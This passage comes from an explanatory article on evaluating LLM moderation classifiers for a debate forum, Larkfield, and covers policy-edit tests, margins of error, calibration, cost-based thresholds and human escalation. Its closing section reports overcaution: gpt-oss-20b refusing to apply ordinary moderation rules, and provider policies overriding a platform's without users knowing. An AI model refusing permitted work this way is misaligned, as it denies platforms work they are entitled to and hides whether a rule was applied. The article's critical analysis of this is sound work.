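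Separate results can also suggest how to fix a classifier. *SemTree* (2026) tested a rule that bans ads for products claimed to make people taller but exempts claims about children's development. A model that received the whole rule as one question flagged 42 listings, 24 of them wrongly. Asking about the claim first and the exemption second reduced the false positives to 5, but the system then missed 3 violations it had caught before.

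### Testing whether the classifier follows the policy

A classifier that performs well under version 4 of the policy may not follow version 5. Larkfield can test for this by making some policy edits that should change the classifier's decisions and some that shouldn't, then running the same comments again.

The first test rewrites the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the top. The verdicts should stay the same. Some models give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Larkfield first measures how often that happens and subtracts it from the rate of changed verdicts after the rewrite.

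The second test changes a clause that affects the verdict. Larkfield uses 100 attacks on veterans, which become violations if the policy protects veterans, and 100 comments reporting abuse, which become violations if Larkfield deletes the exception for such reports. As with other flip pairs, the classifier must get the verdict right under both the original and the edited policy. Reviewers have to check the labels under the edited policy, because another rule may still cover a comment. *SingGuard* (2026), which trains a classifier on edited policies, recomputes its labels for the same reason. Its edits also include narrowing a rule, requiring different evidence and changing which rule takes priority.

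The third test changes an irrelevant clause, such as the limit on links in the spam rule. Verdicts on slurs should stay the same.

| Change to the policy | What should happen | Larkfield's result |
|---|---|---|
| None, same prompt again | Same verdict | 4 of 200 verdicts changed |
| New wording, same meaning | Same verdict | 12 of 200 changed |
| Relevant clause | Opposite verdict | 100 of 200 pairs right |
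| Irrelevant clause | Same verdict | 6 of 200 changed |

A classifier that ignored the policy would pass the first and third tests but score 0 on the second. One that changed its decision with every edit would do better on the second test but fail the other two. Larkfield's classifier uses the policy, but not reliably. It got 70 of the 100 pairs about veterans right, but only 30 of the 100 about reporting abuse. The exception didn't change its decision on the other 70 comments about reporting abuse, of which it flagged 40 under both versions and allowed 30 under both.

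The choice of test comments affects what an evaluation can show. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that 95–96% of two models' verdicts on random Bluesky posts stayed the same as the policy in the prompt became more detailed. This stability is reassuring, but most random posts are harmless under any version of the policy, so the result is little evidence of whether the models would follow a changed rule.

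*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports similar tests on models that judge whether AI agents' actions are safe. People checked that the rewordings kept the policy's meaning. Moving exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs, more than other rewordings usually did. This normal variation can be large. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts when run again with the same wording, compared with 7–9% after a rewording.

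Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went in the right direction. The paper is therefore too harsh in concluding that models react to real changes and to mere rewording "with comparable strength". It calls a changed verdict "unreasonable" if a rewording with the same meaning reversed a clear case. Three of the five rewordings kept the meaning and about half the cases were clear, so roughly 30% of changed verdicts would count as unreasonable even if the changes were random. The reported figures were 18–43%. GPT-5.6-sol's was 31%, even though rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did.

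*Jev-Guard* (2026) shows why a platform should test the exact output it will use. The system, which also judges AI agents, gives both a safety verdict and a choice from a list. When the researchers cut the limit on how long an agent could keep data from 90 days to 30, the safety verdict changed correctly in all six test cases, but the choice from the list remained "compliant". In another test, reversing the order of the list reduced correct answers from 23 of 24 to 18.

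### How certain the results are

Larkfield's classifier got 50% of 200 flip pairs right. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs.

Pairs that share a comment are not independent, because a classifier that misreads the comment will probably fail all of them. Suppose Larkfield had made its 200 pairs from 40 comments with five edits each. If *m* is the number of pairs per comment and *ρ* the correlation between their results, the sample is worth only

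200 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 67 pairs and a margin of 12 points. The image benchmark PolicyShiftBench uses each picture in several prompts, so its scores are less certain than the number of prompts suggests. Weng and colleagues handle the problem by resampling whole cases, with all their verdicts, thousands of times and measuring how much the result varies. Larkfield could do the same with comments.

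When Larkfield compares two classifiers on the same pairs, it should look at the pairs where they differ. Suppose that among the 200 independent pairs, there are 30 that only classifier A gets right and 14 that only classifier B gets right. A leads by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6.5, so it is probably better. Someone who compared the classifiers' separate scores, each with a 7-point margin of error, might wrongly conclude that the test was inconclusive.

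### Scoring against divided reviewers

Reviewers who have read the policy carefully can still disagree, for example about whether a joke is an attack. Suppose ten reviewers each judge the same 100 comments of this kind and split seven to three on every one. A classifier that always gives the majority's verdict will agree with 70% of the individual answers. No classifier can do better, so a score of 65% is close to the maximum.

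Two reviewers picked at random would agree only 53% of the time. Predicting the most common answer is easier than predicting one reviewer's answer, so the classifier's higher score doesn't mean it applies the policy better than they do.

If the classifier returns a probability, Larkfield can compare it with the share of reviewers who chose "violation". Wróbel and colleagues trained Bielik Guard on such shares, so a text that 66% of people call hateful has a different training label from one that everyone calls hateful. For yes-or-no tests, they counted a text as harmful if at least 60% of annotators agreed. Another cut-off would change the reference labels, so a platform should report the one it used. It should also report results with and without the contested comments. If it has human reviewers available, it can treat "escalate" as the correct answer for contested comments.

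### Choosing a threshold from the costs of mistakes

A platform that removes comments automatically has to weigh wrongful removals against missed violations. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is a violation, *c*_FP the cost of a wrongful removal and *c*_FN the cost of a missed violation. Removing the comment costs (1 − *p*)*c*_FP on average and leaving it up costs *p**c*_FN. Removal is therefore cheaper when

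*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

Larkfield exists for debate and considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a missed violation, so its threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. An app for young children, where a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, should use a threshold of 0.1. A comment with a 40% chance of being a violation would stay up on Larkfield and come down in the app.

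The supplier's default setting may suit neither platform. The table shows the monthly cost of removing everything the classifier flags at that setting, assuming the app has the same traffic as Larkfield.

| Platform | Remove everything flagged | Remove nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 19,800 × 9 + 1,000 × 1 = 179,200 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
| Children's app | 19,800 × 1 + 1,000 × 9 = 28,800 | 10,000 × 9 = 90,000 |

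The classifier is useful to the app at its default setting, but Larkfield would be better off with no automatic removals. Every evaluation should compare the classifier with that alternative.

### Why thresholds need calibrated scores

The cost formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of comments with a score of 0.9 are violations. Larkfield has good reason to doubt that its classifier's scores are calibrated, because only 31% of the comments it flags at the default threshold of 0.5 are violations. If the scores were calibrated, at least half would be.

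One cause is the change in prevalence. Suppose the scores were calibrated on the supplier's test set, where half the comments were violations. A score of 0.9 there means the odds that the comment is a violation are 9 to 1. At Larkfield, the odds that an average comment is a violation are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for a comment with the same score fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This assumes that violations look the same in both places, and that harmless comments do too.

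Language models can also be overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated classifiers on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. If the same gap held for Larkfield's violations, Larkfield would remove comments with only a 74% chance of breaking the rules, below the 90% it requires.

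A common measure of this problem is expected calibration error. It groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The error ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Hu reduced it with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a number *T*:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)), where *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

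With *T* = 6, roughly the best value for several of the models, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. The adjustment cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size. The scores keep their order and stay on the same side of 0.5, but which ones pass a threshold of 0.9 changes. Larkfield would have to choose *T* on one set of its own comments, weighted to match ordinary traffic, and check the result on another.

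Some classifiers produce scores that leave little room to adjust the decision threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a classifier that reasoned before answering, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that answered without reasoning first had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

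### Which comments to send to people

Human review adds a third choice besides leaving a comment up or removing it. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats escalation as a trade-off between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review. If a review costs Larkfield 0.3 on the same scale and reviewers always decide correctly, Larkfield should leave up comments with a probability of violation below 0.3, remove those above 0.967 and send the rest to reviewers. Under the same assumptions, the children's app should leave up comments below 0.033 and remove those above 0.7.

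Hu tested a simpler rule that sends people the half of the items where the model is least confident. The average error rate on the remaining items fell from 26% to 15%. For Qwen2.5-32B it fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but for OLMo it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, even though OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error. A model's average confidence can roughly match its accuracy even when its confidence in each verdict is a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong, so Larkfield needs to measure both.

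Reviewing the least confident verdicts, those with scores near 0.5, is the right approach only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Larkfield can't review half a million comments a month, but it should still send reviewers a small random sample of confident verdicts, because otherwise nobody will discover the classifier's high-confidence mistakes.

Hu also compares models by weighting false flags and misses, and recommends OLMo when at most 5% of content is harmful and both errors count equally. OLMo wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. At 1% prevalence, that makes about 102 mistakes per 1,000 items, compared with 10 if nothing is flagged. The recommendation therefore only identifies the model that made the fewest mistakes at its default setting, and a higher threshold would probably improve all of them.

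Larkfield might also train a second model to predict when the classifier is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this from the classifier's internal state, using examples labelled under the platform's own policy. The method made three classifiers follow the chosen policy more closely on two datasets, without retraining them. A platform would need access to the classifier's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

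### Can small platforms afford this?

At a minute per judgment, two reviewers would need a combined 100 hours to each label Larkfield's 3,000 comments. A volunteer-run forum can't do that, and perhaps only a few large companies could repeat it after every policy change.

Most of the labeling work goes into estimating recall when violations are rare. Testing whether a classifier follows the policy takes much less work. The rewording and irrelevant-clause tests need no labels, because they only compare the classifier's decisions with each other. Fifty flip pairs give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is enough to detect a classifier that ignores the policy. Two people could label them under both policies in a little over three hours. Reading 100 recent flags would give a rough estimate of precision in less than two hours.

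Running the classifier can be cheap too, since Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE to run on one consumer graphics card. Language models can also do some of the labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that using them cut Pinterest's cost per label by about 95%, but Pinterest still checks the models' labels against people's. A small forum would have to check them too, particularly if the classifier and the labelling model are similar enough to make the same mistakes.

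Measuring recall still requires reviewing many comments, because finding 100 violations at 1% prevalence takes about 10,000 random comments. A small forum will probably have to rely on user reports and accept that it doesn't know how many violations it misses. Forums with similar rules could share flip pairs, though they should keep some private so that suppliers can't train on them.

### Should a classifier follow every policy?

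If a test scores a classifier only on how well it follows a policy, the classifier can get a perfect score by following a terrible one. A government could write a rule against criticising its leaders, and a classifier that applied written policies more accurately would make that rule cheaper to enforce. Some people therefore think classifiers should refuse to apply certain policies.

General-purpose models already have limits of this kind. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that these models are supposed to follow a platform's instructions unless those conflict with higher-ranking instructions, such as the model provider's. This could stop some abuse, but it also lets the provider's policy override the platform's without users knowing.

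Refusals can also do damage when the policy is legitimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for most of the texts in GMP, even though GMP's rules were ordinary. A wrong verdict is worse than an open refusal, because a platform that receives "no violation" can't tell whether the classifier applied the rule or refused to apply it.

It is also hard to tell from a policy's text how someone will use it. A rule to flag every post that mentions a protest could help a newspaper find witnesses or help the police find protesters. The wording is the same in both cases, so a provider that wants to prevent abuse has to consider who its customers are. Anyone can avoid that check by downloading an open model.

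The case for refusal is stronger for a few policies that no legitimate platform needs, such as one that permits child sexual abuse material. The provider should publish a list of these policies, and the classifier should return an explicit refusal instead of a verdict when given one of them. An evaluation can then also report how often the classifier refuses the listed policies and how often it refuses any others. The tests of policy following would cover only policies the provider has agreed to support.
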